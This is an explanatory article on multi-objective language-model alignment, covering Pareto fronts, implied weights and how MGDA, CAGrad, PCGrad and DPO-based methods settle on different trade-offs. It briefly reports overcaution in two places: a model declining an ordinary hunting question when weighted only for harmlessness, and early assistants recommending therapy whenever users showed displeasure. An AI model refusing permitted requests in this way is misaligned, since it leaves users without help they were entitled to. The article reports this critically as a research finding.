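# Is preference-conditioned alignment needed when multi-objective training methods stop at different Pareto points?

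## Several objectives, one model: what a Pareto front and a preference vector are

Multi-objective alignment means training one language model for several qualities at once. The usual pair is helpfulness and harmlessness, but researchers also use honesty, humour, brevity and faithfulness to a source text. Each quality is an objective with its own loss, which training should lower, or reward, which training should raise. On many requests one answer can do well on every objective, as a clear and polite answer about grammar does, but on others the objectives conflict.

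In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter model, "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" Along with the request, the model takes weights that set how much helpfulness and harmlessness should count. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, geese, turkeys, elk, moose and bear. With the weight split evenly, it gave a shorter list and told the user to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. Refusing is a safe way to score well when only harmlessness is rewarded, though many readers will find the refusal excessive.

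Many training methods take no such statement, but the resulting model still handles the hunting question in some way. Different methods end at different trade-offs, none better than the others on every objective. One can accept whatever trade-off the algorithm produces, ask the developer to state one, or let the user set it as an input to the model. Whether a model needs that last option depends partly on what a trade-off is and where it comes from when nobody states it.

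### How a model learns from comparisons

The training data is usually a set of comparisons, each containing a request and two answers, one of which a judge preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons in two steps, after an initial round of fine-tuning on good examples. Developers first train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) gives the standard loss on one comparison as −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the score of the preferred answer, r⁻ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty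 for drifting far from the starting model. With several objectives, they can train one reward model for each.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. Write q for the request, a⁺ and a⁻ for the preferred and rejected answers, π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of the starting model. The DPO loss, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply to each objective separately, is

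L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(a⁺|q) / π₀(a⁺|q)) − β log(π(a⁻|q) / π₀(a⁻|q)) ) ]

where E stands for the average over the dataset. Each ratio measures how much likelier training has made an answer. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and the constant β governs how far the model moves from its starting point. Two sets of comparisons, one labelled for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, therefore give two losses on the same parameters.

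Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict sharply. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two datasets that crowdworkers produced for the AI company Anthropic. For one, they chose the more helpful of two replies; for the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. A reward model trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance on the other. If it had simply learned nothing about the other objective, it would have scored at chance, so in these data the features that raised one score tended to lower the other.

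### Dominance, the Pareto front and stationarity

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose three models have losses of (1, 4), (3, 2) and (4, 3) on helpfulness and harmlessness. The second dominates the third because both its losses are lower. Neither of the first two dominates the other, because each has the lower loss on one objective. The Pareto front is the set of all outcomes the model can reach that no other reachable outcome dominates. The parameter settings that produce these outcomes are called Pareto optimal, and together they form the Pareto set. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, a survey by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), also defines a weaker property. A setting is weakly Pareto optimal if no other setting beats it on every objective at once, though another may still tie with it on some objectives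 and beat it on the rest.

We can discard the third model from the losses alone, but ranking the first two also requires a judgement about how much each objective matters.

Nobody can compare a language model with every other setting of its parameters, so training uses gradients, each of which gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines two gradients as conflicting when their inner product is negative, meaning they point more than 90 degrees apart. A small step of size η against the gradient of the first loss changes the second loss by about −η times that inner product, so the second loss rises when the gradients conflict. With two objectives, some direction still lowers both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or at least one of them is zero.

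A parameter setting from which no small step improves all objectives at once is a Pareto-stationary point. An equivalent condition is that some weights λ₁, …, λₘ, none negative and summing to one, make the gradients cancel:

λ₁∇L₁ + … + λₘ∇Lₘ = 0

These are the implied weights, and they exist at such a point whether or not anyone chose them. They act as an exchange rate between the objectives. If the weights on two objectives are 0.75 and 0.25, a tiny step that lowers the first loss raises the second by three times as much. More than one list of weights may satisfy the condition at a given point, so *Optimization on Pareto sets* (2023) defines them as a set.

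Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that every Pareto-optimal setting is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto-stationary setting may not be Pareto optimal. One reason is that stationarity depends only on the slopes at a single point, so a much better setting may exist beyond a region where the losses rise. Another is that a zero gradient on one objective is enough to satisfy the condition, because all the weight can go on that objective and none on the others.

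*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) shows the second failure in a two-parameter problem. The first loss is the squared distance from the point (0, 1). The second is zero everywhere on the circle of radius one around the origin and rises steeply on either side. Both losses are zero at (0, 1), so that point is best for both and there is no trade-off to make. But the gradient of the second loss is zero everywhere on the circle, so every point on it is Pareto stationary. At (1, 0), for instance, the losses are 2 and 0, so (0, 1) dominates it. The point (1, 0) is still weakly Pareto optimal, because the second loss can't go below zero. In the paper's test, the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which computes its own weights, stalled near the circle.

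*Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) states that every Pareto-stationary point is also Pareto optimal when the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards like a bowl in every direction. The losses of a large neural network are not strongly convex, so for a language model, stationarity shows only that training may have reached the front.

### Stating the weights

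The simplest way to choose among non-dominated points is the weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation: multiply each objective by a fixed weight, add the results, and train on the total. A preference vector is a list of such weights, none negative and summing to one, that states how much each objective matters. If every weight is positive, the setting that minimises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, because any setting that dominated it would have a lower total. With a zero weight somewhere, the guarantee shrinks to weak optimality. (Some fronts also have stretches that no weighted sum reaches.)

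When a model is trained on a weighted sum of objectives, the stated weights match the implied ones at convergence. The gradient of the sum is the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, so when it reaches zero, the stated weights satisfy the stationarity condition. In practice the match is approximate, because developers often stop after a fixed amount of training, not when the gradients have cancelled. Vári-Kakas and colleagues, for example, train for a single pass through the data.

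A developer can fix the preference vector before training, which yields one model with one trade-off, so serving ten vectors takes ten training runs. Alternatively, the developer can train a single preference-conditioned model, which receives the vector as an input and learns to change its behaviour with it. In the notation of *Preference Orchestrator* (2025), the probability of an answer then depends on both the request and the weights in the vector. Lee and colleagues write the vector into the prompt as plain text, so a request may begin with "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training they draw many vectors and reward each answer by the weighted sum that its prompt specifies. Papers use the name "MORLHF", short for multi-objective RLHF, inconsistently. Paunova describes it as learning a single conditioned model, while Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues use it for training one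 model per vector.

### Where the weights come from when nobody states them

A missing preference vector often means equal weights by default. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that methods aiming at a single solution usually treat all objectives as equally important. Vári-Kakas and colleagues defend equal weights as a neutral baseline for their experiment because their four datasets share a source and a distribution of prompts and have no built-in ranking, but they grant that an application might need to put safety first. Equal weights are still a preference vector, and their effect depends on the scale of each loss. If one loss is multiplied by ten, it counts ten times as heavily under equal weights.

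In other cases the algorithm computes the weights. A gradient-combining method recalculates the mix of the objectives' gradients at each step, so there is no fixed weight vector during training, and the weights implied at the end depend on the path training took. Vári-Kakas and colleagues present this as an advantage because it replaces manual tuning. Chen and colleagues, who developed the reward-free method, consider it a defect of MGDA, which they say may converge to arbitrary stationary points that do not reflect the trade-off a user specified.

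The weights may also be implicit in a single dataset that mixes the objectives. If 60 per cent of the comparisons in a pooled dataset concern helpfulness and 40 per cent harmlessness, the average loss is exactly 0.6 times the helpfulness loss plus 0.4 times the harmlessness loss. Whoever decided how many comparisons of each kind to collect has therefore set the weights, perhaps without noticing. Bai and colleagues varied the helpfulness share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, holding the total at 42,000 comparisons, and their reward models' accuracy on each objective changed with the mix. They also weighted the losses explicitly, and found that raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 per cent in a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5 per cent in a 52-billion-parameter model. Larger models may be better at telling the two kinds of request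 apart, which would make the exact proportions matter less.

The finished assistants showed the effect too. At an earlier stage of the same project, many models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness. They partly corrected this by training on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts, which changed the trade-off between the two objectives by changing the data.

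Inferring the implicit weights from the proportions is harder than the arithmetic suggests. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the objective behind each comparison as "hidden context", which influenced the judge but is missing from the reward model's input. The paper proves that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of this kind ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives.

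In the hunting question, suppose helpfulness judges rank the full list first, the cautious list second and the refusal last, and harmlessness judges rank them in reverse. If 60 per cent of the comparisons between each pair come from helpfulness judges, the full list wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, the cautious list 50 per cent and the refusal 40 per cent. If their share is 40 per cent, the order reverses. The cautious list never ranks first alone, whatever the share, although a weighted sum of two separate rewards could put it first if it scored close to the best answer on both. Weighting the comparisons is therefore not equivalent to weighting the rewards, and a developer who adjusts the data mix to get a compromise may not get one.

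### A pair of losses to work with

Two losses with two parameters, x and y, are enough to make implied weights visible:

L₁ = (x − 1)² + y²

L₂ = (x + 1)² + y²

L₁ is the squared distance from the point (1, 0) and L₂ the squared distance from (−1, 0). One may think of them as a helpfulness loss and a harmlessness loss whose best settings lie two units apart. Their gradients are (2(x − 1), 2y) and (2(x + 1), 2y). Put a weight w on L₁ and 1 − w on L₂, and require the weighted gradients to cancel. The second coordinate gives 2y = 0, so y must be zero. The first gives

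w(x − 1) + (1 − w)(x + 1) = x + 1 − 2w = 0

and therefore w = (1 + x)/2. Since w has to lie between 0 and 1, x has to lie between −1 and 1. The Pareto-stationary points are thus the segment between the two best settings, and because both losses are strongly convex, that segment is also the Pareto set. Beyond it no weights work: at (3, 0) both gradients point the same way, and a step to the left lowers both losses. *Efficient First-Order Optimization on the Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Learning* (2025) runs the same check, at the same point, on a nearly identical pair of losses.

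| x (with y = 0) | L₁ | L₂ | Implied weight on L₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Each point on the segment has exactly one implied weight, so we can work out from where training stopped which preference vector would have led there. A language model has billions of parameters and non-convex losses, which make its implied weights much harder to establish. But choosing between points is just as hard in both cases. Moving from x = −0.5 to x = 0.5 lowers L₁ by 2 and raises L₂ by 2, and nothing in the two formulas favours either point.

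## Why methods without a preference vector stop at different points

Every point on the segment between the two best settings is Pareto stationary, so a method that stops as soon as it reaches stationarity could stop at any of them. With fixed weights, the two-parameter example gives two equations in two unknowns, so it has a single stopping point. A method that recomputes its weights at every step stops when some choice of weights makes the gradients cancel. The weight w is then a third unknown, so the two equations have a line of solutions. With m objectives, m − 1 weights are free, so the set of possible stopping points typically has m − 1 dimensions.

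Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* that MGDA can't control which Pareto point it reaches, because it stops at any point in the Pareto set. The point it reaches depends on where training starts, how the losses are scaled, and the rule that turns gradients into a step.

### The step that MGDA takes

MGDA picks the step that does the most for whichever objective gains least from it. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss Lᵢ. If the parameters move a tiny distance against a direction d, then Lᵢ falls at the rate gᵢ·d, and the smallest of these products is the worst-case improvement. Among all directions of length at most one, MGDA looks for the one that solves

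max over d of ( min over i of gᵢ·d )

A direction has as many coordinates as the model has parameters, so nobody wants to search for it directly. But the smallest of several numbers is also their smallest weighted average, since no average can lie below its lowest member. The inner minimum can therefore run over weights w₁, …, wₘ, none negative and summing to one, and the quantity inside becomes (w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ)·d. This expression is linear in d and linear in w, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets, so swapping the maximum and the minimum does not change the answer. Once the weights are fixed, the best d points along the weighted average of the gradients, and the product equals that average's length. The remaining problem is

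min over w of ‖w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ‖

MGDA solves the minimum-norm problem, which is to find the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. The dual problem is to find the direction with the best worst-case improvement across the objectives. The shortest average points in that direction, and its length is the size of that improvement. For two objectives, the weighted averages form the straight line between the tips of the two gradients, and MGDA takes the point on it nearest the origin.

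Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, brought the algorithm to deep networks. They cite a 2012 result by Jean-Antoine Désidéri: either the shortest vector is zero and the point is Pareto stationary, or a small step against it lowers every loss. *Barzilai-Borwein Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization Problems with Variable Trade-off Metrics* (2023) recommends solving for the weights because there is only one per objective. With two objectives a single number is left to find, even for a model with billions of parameters, and Sener and Koltun give it in closed form:

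w₁ = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

If the formula gives a value above 1, the weight is 1, and if it gives a value below 0, the weight is 0.

### Equal falls and lasting gaps

Suppose that all the weights are positive at the shortest vector d. Moving a little weight from objective j to objective i changes d by a small multiple of gᵢ − gⱼ. The weight could equally well move the other way, so if either change altered the length of d to first order, one of the two would shorten it. Neither can, because d is already the shortest. Hence d·(gᵢ − gⱼ) = 0, or

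gᵢ·d = gⱼ·d = ‖d‖²

All the losses therefore fall at the same rate, which Li and colleagues prove for vanishingly small steps. If one loss starts 2.4 higher than another, it also ends 2.4 higher, as long as both weights stay positive. Li and colleagues consider this a defect, because an objective with little room to improve slows down one that could still improve a lot.

When an objective has zero weight, its weight can only increase, so the same argument gives gᵢ·d ≥ ‖d‖². MGDA therefore gives an objective zero weight only where steps taken for the other objectives already reduce its loss at least as fast as theirs. While its weight is zero, the gap between its loss and the others can change.

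Because every loss falls at every step, the starting point also limits where a run can end. *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021) describes such solvers as starting from an arbitrary point and moving through a series of points, each of which dominates the one before. The final point must therefore be at least as good as the first on every objective. In the two-parameter example, a run from (0.6, 1) begins with L₁ = 1.16 and L₂ = 3.56. The only points of the Pareto set that match or improve on both losses lie between x = −0.08 and x = 0.89, so any method that never raises a loss must stop in that range. The range is narrower for starting points nearer the Pareto set, and a run that starts on the set cannot move.

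### Three rules from one start

The gradients at (0.6, 1) are g₁ = (−0.8, 2) and g₂ = (3.2, 2). Three rules that use no preference vector start at this point and take very small steps.

With equal weights, the average of the two gradients is (2x, 2y), which points directly away from the origin. Training moves the opposite way, so it follows a straight line to (0, 0) from any starting point.

For MGDA, g₂ − g₁ is (4, 0), so the formula gives w₁ = 12.8/16 = 0.8. The combined gradient is 0.8 × (−0.8, 2) + 0.2 × (3.2, 2) = (0, 2), so x does not change, and the weight stays at 0.8 until training stops at (0.6, 0). Both losses fall by 1, L₁ from 1.16 to 0.16 and L₂ from 3.56 to 2.56. Here L₂ − L₁ always equals 4x, so the gap between the losses stays constant exactly when x does. A run from (−0.6, 1) would stop at x = −0.6 for the same reason.

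**MGDA on unit-length gradients** divides each gradient by its own length before finding the shortest vector. Li and colleagues build GAPO on it, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues test it under the name MGDA-Normalised. The point nearest the origin on the line between the tips of two unit vectors is the midpoint, so the two directions always get equal weight. In the example, the unit vector u₁ points directly away from (1, 0) and u₂ directly away from (−1, 0). A step against their average shortens the distances to both points at the same rate, u₁·(u₁ + u₂)/2 = (1 + u₁·u₂)/2, so the difference between the distances stays constant. At the start the distances are √1.16 = 1.077 and √3.56 = 1.887, which differ by 0.810. On the segment they are 1 − x and 1 + x, which differ by 2x, so training stops at x = 0.405.

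Under the unit-length rule, L₂ falls by 1.59 and L₁ by 0.81. Li and colleagues prove more generally that the losses fall in proportion to the lengths of their gradients when every weight lies strictly between 0 and 1. In this example, the loss further from its minimum is steeper, so it falls faster than it would under MGDA.

| Rule | Stops at x | L₁ | L₂ | Implied weight on L₁ | Stops at x when L₂ is multiplied by 4 |
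|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| MGDA | 0.60 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| MGDA on unit-length gradients | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.97 | 0.7 | 0.40 |

All three outcomes are Pareto optimal and none dominates another.

### Changing the scale of one loss

The last column of the table comes from multiplying L₂ by 4. This doesn't change which points are Pareto optimal or what anyone wants from the model. A developer can rescale a loss this way without meaning to express a preference, for instance by summing one loss over the words of an answer while averaging the other.

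With equal weights, the horizontal parts of the gradients now cancel when (x − 1) + 4(x + 1) = 0, or x = −0.6, so training ends much nearer to the best setting for the rescaled loss. L₁ finishes at 2.56, more than double its starting value.

MGDA's stopping point moves in the opposite direction. The second gradient at the start is now (12.8, 8), and the formula gives w₁ = 222.08/220.96, slightly more than 1, so all the weight goes to L₁ and the parameters move straight toward (1, 0). Along this line, the rescaled L₂ falls faster than L₁ even though it has no weight. At about (0.63, 0.92), the two losses fall at the same rate and the second weight turns positive. From there on, the gap 4L₂ − L₁ stays at 13.06. On the segment, that gap equals 3x² + 10x + 3, so MGDA stops at x ≈ 0.81. In terms of the original losses, the implied weight on L₁ has risen from 0.8 to 0.90, while under equal weights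 it has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2.

The shifts are opposite because an average of vectors leans towards the longest one, while the shortest vector ending on the line between two vectors' tips lies near the shorter of the two. MGDA requires equal falls in the losses, and a fall of 1 in 4L₂ is a fall of only 0.25 in L₂, so multiplying L₂ by 4 reduces the progress MGDA requires on it to a quarter. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) describes the same contrast outside model training, where a linear projection of the gradients can favour the objective that varies most and the shortest vector can favour the one that varies least. The paper proposes the average of the two as a compromise.

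The unit-length variant stops at 0.40 in both cases, because dividing a gradient by its length removes any constant factor. Its stopping point still depends on the starting point, though. A run from (0, 1) would begin at equal distances from the two best settings and so end at x = 0.

### CAGrad: an average with a bounded correction

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which Liu and colleagues introduced, aims for the minimum of the average loss but protects the worst-off objective on the way there. Let g₀ be the average of the gradients. At each step CAGrad solves

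max over d of ( min over i of gᵢ·d ), subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

CAGrad and MGDA both maximise the worst-case improvement, but MGDA searches a ball around zero, while CAGrad searches a ball around the average gradient g₀, with a radius that the developer sets through the constant c. CAGrad's solution is g₀ plus a correction of length c‖g₀‖ along some weighted average of the gradients. With c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary training on the average loss. As c grows without limit, its direction approaches MGDA's.

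If c is less than 1, the correction is always shorter than g₀ and cannot cancel it. The update is then zero only where g₀ is zero, which is where the average loss is stationary. Squaring the constraint and rearranging it also gives

2 g₀·d ≥ ‖d‖² + (1 − c²)‖g₀‖²

The right-hand side is positive wherever g₀ is not zero, so every sufficiently small step lowers the average loss. Liu and colleagues use this to bound the squared length of g₀, summed over all steps. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − c²), which is 1.3 for c = 0.5 and 5.3 for c = 0.9, so the guarantee weakens as the correction grows. When c reaches 1, the guarantee no longer holds, and CAGrad may stop at Pareto-stationary points where g₀ is not zero.

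At (0.6, 0) on the segment, the gradients are (−0.8, 0) and (3.2, 0), and MGDA stops there. CAGrad keeps moving. The average gradient is (1.2, 0), and with c = 0.5, CAGrad may choose any d within 0.6 of it. The choice that raises L₁ least is (0.6, 0), so the parameters move left, L₁ rises, and training continues at half the speed of plain averaging until it reaches x = 0. With L₂ multiplied by 4, it would end at −0.6. CAGrad with c below 1 therefore ends where equal weighting would and is just as sensitive to the scale of the losses, though its correction changes the route. Liu and colleagues note that another main objective could replace the average. Chen and colleagues, in their work on reward-free alignment, use the user's stated weights instead and clip the correction.

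PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), an older method that Liu and colleagues compare with theirs, also averages gradients but stops at a different point. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other and averages the rest. In the example, the gradients conflict only inside the circle of radius one around the origin. From (0.6, 1), PCGrad first follows the equal-weights line. Once inside the circle, it shrinks the distances to the two best settings by the same percentage at each step, which preserves their ratio. It stops on the segment at about x = 0.28, with an implied weight of 0.64 on L₁, because the gradients there are exactly opposed and the projection removes both.

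### What DPO's common starting value implies

The starting gap between two losses generally depends on arbitrary choices in how developers define them. DPO is an exception because its training usually begins from the reference model, so π and π₀ are identical at the first step. Both probability ratios are then 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss on every comparison is −log σ(0) = −log ½ = log 2, or about 0.693. This holds for any dataset, objective or value of β.

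The DPO losses are therefore all equal at the start, and idealised MGDA keeps them equal while all its weights are positive. With two objectives, both weights are positive wherever the gradients conflict. If the weights stay positive throughout and training reaches the Pareto set, all the losses end at the same value v. No other model can have a highest loss below v, because it would beat the final model on every objective. Under these conditions, MGDA minimises the highest DPO loss. This is a specific trade-off that can be read as egalitarian, so the objection that MGDA's stopping point is arbitrary is weaker here than for losses with unrelated starting values. In the two-parameter example, the losses are equal only on the line x = 0, and from any start on that line MGDA stops at the same point as equal weights.

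But equal losses do not mean the model has done equally well on both objectives. Suppose 70 per cent of the labels in the helpfulness data and 95 per cent of those in the harmlessness data are right, and nothing in the text reveals which are wrong. Unless a model memorises individual labels, its average loss cannot fall below about 0.61 on the helpfulness data or 0.20 on the harmlessness data. If both weights stay positive until the helpfulness loss reaches its minimum of 0.61, the harmlessness loss will also have fallen only to 0.61. MGDA then stops because the helpfulness gradient is zero, so noise in the helpfulness data has limited what the model learns from the harmlessness data.

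Scale matters again because of the constant β. At the reference model, the gradient of a DPO loss is proportional to β, so doubling β for one objective doubles its starting gradient but leaves its starting loss at log 2. Half the change in log-probabilities then produces the same loss. MGDA would still tend toward equal losses, but would reach them with less change in behaviour on that objective. The unit-length variant does not keep the losses equal even without this change in β, because steeper losses fall faster under it. MGDA-Decoupled computes its weights after dividing each gradient by its loss, so it agrees with plain MGDA at the first step, when all the losses are equal, but can diverge from it later.

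### Minibatches, Adam and non-convex losses

These results assume exact gradients and tiny steps, and the stopping points in the example also depend on convex losses. Language model training meets none of these conditions.

A developer estimates each gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data. The sampling errors have little effect on an ordinary weighted sum, because they average out over many steps. MGDA, however, computes its weights from the same noisy gradients that it then combines, and *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) notes that this biases both the weights and the resulting direction in the plain stochastic version. Suppose MGDA is at its stopping point (0.6, 0), where the horizontal gradients are −0.8 and 3.2, and sampling error raises or lowers the first by 1.2 with equal probability. Half the time the estimate is −2.0, the two gradients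 still have opposite signs, and the shortest vector is zero. The other half of the time the estimate is 0.4, both gradients appear to point the same way, and MGDA takes a step of 0.4. The average step is therefore 0.2, although the exact gradients would give a step of zero. The drift continues until x = 0.4, where the first estimate no longer turns positive, so random error moves the stopping point as far as a change of rule did.

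In a model with billions of parameters, most of the sampling error is probably unrelated to the direction of any gradient and just lengthens the gradient estimates. MGDA gives less weight to longer vectors, so it would tend to give less weight to an objective with noisier data or a smaller minibatch.

Adam, the optimiser in many of these experiments, changes the combined direction further by dividing each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Without running averages, Adam would move every parameter the same distance at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. The unit-length variant would then move diagonally from (0.6, 1), reach x = 0 when y is still 0.4, and end at (0, 0) instead of stopping at x = 0.40. Along the diagonal, L₁ falls from 1.16 to 0.98 and then climbs back to 1.16, so the method no longer guarantees that every loss falls at every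 step. Real Adam smooths its estimates over many steps and would usually distort the path less.

To save memory, Li and colleagues use only the gradients of the model's last layer. Hoang and colleagues, who fine-tune on several languages at once, instead divide the parameters into blocks and solve MGDA's problem separately in each. Every step still lowers every loss if the gradients are exact and the step is small, but the method now stops when the gradients cancel within each block, possibly under different weights. Hoang and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal setting meets this condition, but settings that are not Pareto-optimal can meet it too, even with simple convex losses. Suppose the two losses are the squared distances from (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and x and y are separate blocks. At (0.5, −0.5), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 cancel the gradients in x, and weights of 0.25 and 0.75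 cancel them in y. Training stops there with both losses at 2.5, although both are 2 at the origin. Such a point has no single list of implied weights. Their block version of CAGrad avoids this problem when c is below 1, because it then stops only where the average loss is stationary.

When the losses are not convex, training can end at different points even with fixed weights, because the weighted sum can have several stationary points. Liu and colleagues ran each method from five starting points on a two-parameter problem with a steep curved valley, using Adam throughout. Training on the average loss got stuck in two of the five runs, jumping between the walls of the valley without advancing along its floor. MGDA and PCGrad always reached the Pareto set, but where they reached it depended on the starting point. CAGrad reached the minimum of the average loss.

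Liu and colleagues then trained a small image network to recognise two overlapping pictures, a garment and a handwritten digit. Over three runs, PCGrad mainly lowered the loss on one task and MGDA the loss on the other. Raising CAGrad's parameter c moved its results from those of plain averaging towards those of MGDA. In theory, CAGrad reaches a stationary point of the average loss for every c below 1, but Liu and colleagues point out that in a non-convex network different values of c may lead to different stationary points.

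The differences can be large in networks of a more practical size. On NYU-v2, an image dataset with three tasks, Liu and colleagues report that a network trained with equal weights scored 39.3 on segmentation (labelling the regions of an image) and averaged 28.2 degrees of error in estimating surface orientation. With MGDA, the same architecture did worse on segmentation, scoring 30.5, but its average orientation error fell to 24.9 degrees, so neither result dominates the other.

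In another of their experiments, the objectives were not equally important to the developer. The task was to classify images with only 500 labelled examples, and two auxiliary losses on unlabelled images were there only to help. Weights from an existing method gave an accuracy of 67.1 per cent. Adding MGDA cut it to 49.3 per cent, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its neglect of the main task. MGDA had no input for specifying that the auxiliary losses mattered only as a means to better classification.

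## Where such methods have ended up in language models

Researchers have tried many of these rules on language models, and their results tables show which models dominate others. A dominated model is off the Pareto front, but the tables can't establish that any model is on it, because nobody has tried every alternative. When neither of two models dominates the other, the methods may have reached different points on the front, both may have stopped short of it, or the difference may be within the evaluation's sampling error.

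### Gaps within sampling error

Vári-Kakas and colleagues compare four ways of weighting DPO losses. The simplest keeps the weights equal throughout. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, multiplies each objective's weight by e^(ηLᵢ) at every step and rescales the weights to sum to one, so weight moves towards the highest loss. With η = 0.1, the value in the experiment, a loss that stays 0.05 above another for 1,000 steps gains about 150 times as much weight relative to it. MGDA-Normalised is the unit-length rule from the two-parameter example. MGDA-Decoupled, the method the paper proposes, looks for the weights that minimise

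‖c₁∇L₁/L₁ + … + cₘ∇Lₘ/Lₘ‖

and then applies those weights to the ordinary gradients. A loss that is large relative to its slope is probably far from its minimum, and this rule gives it more weight.

In the two-parameter example, MGDA-Decoupled stops where the two losses are equal, whatever the starting point. On the segment between the two best settings, its weights are (1 − x)/2 and (1 + x)/2, and the combined gradient is (1 + x)² − (1 − x)² = 4x, which is zero only at x = 0, where the losses are equal. The same condition applies to any two losses with opposing, nonzero gradients, because the weights cancel the divided gradients and so cancel the ordinary ones only if both divisors are the same. But the method loses MGDA's guarantee that every small step lowers every loss. At (0.6, 0), for instance, it moves left and L₁ rises.

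GroupDRO's weights also stop changing only when the losses that still have weight are equal. Under ideal conditions, plain MGDA keeps two conflicting DPO losses equal from the start. With DPO losses, all three rules therefore lead to much the same trade-off, and we should expect their results to be similar.

The experiment used two small models, Gemma-2-2b-it with 2.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with half a billion. The training data came from UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, rated from 1 to 5 on instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. Vári-Kakas and colleagues built one set of comparisons per objective. They also ran a baseline called CDPO, which adds up the four ratings and applies ordinary DPO to the totals. On 15,000 held-out prompts, GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the answer in the dataset that had the highest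 total rating. Subtracting the percentage of losses from the percentage of wins gives these net win rates:

| Model | Method | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |
| Gemma | GroupDRO | 5.3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 11.4 |
| Gemma | Equal weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Gemma | MGDA-Normalised | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.9 | 11.0 |
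| Gemma | CDPO | 4.7 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemma | Starting model | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| Qwen | MGDA-Decoupled | −52.0 | −43.7 | −57.1 | −51.4 |
| Qwen | GroupDRO | −52.5 | −44.2 | −57.7 | −52.1 |
| Qwen | Equal weights | −53.4 | −44.5 | −57.4 | −51.7 |
| Qwen | MGDA-Normalised | −52.7 | −42.6 | −56.8 | −51.0 |
| Qwen | CDPO | −53.6 | −44.2 | −58.8 | −51.7 |
| Qwen | Starting model | −57.4 | −45.2 | −61.4 | −54.9 |

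On Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled and GroupDRO both dominate MGDA-Normalised, but neither dominates the other. MGDA-Decoupled also dominates equal weights. On Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled dominates equal weights and GroupDRO, but not MGDA-Normalised.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues read the Qwen result as a sign that MGDA-Decoupled and MGDA-Normalised "gravitate towards distinct non-dominated stationary points on the Pareto front". Since neither method takes a preference vector, they consider the trade-offs to be inherent to the algorithms. They distinguish moving along the front from moving towards it, and they count the win over equal weights as moving towards it. They mention preference-conditioned models only as a parallel line of research on steerability and don't include one in their experiments.

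The gaps are very small for such conclusions. Each judged prompt counts as +1, 0 or −1, so with 15,000 prompts the standard error of a Gemma net win rate is 0.6 to 0.8 points. The difference between two models would have a standard error of 0.8 to 1.1 points if the judgements were independent, but it is somewhat smaller because the models answer the same prompts. On Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled differs from GroupDRO by 1.3, −0.7, 0.5 and 0.8 points, and from equal weights by 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. On Qwen, it differs from MGDA-Normalised by 0.7, −1.1, −0.3 and −0.4.

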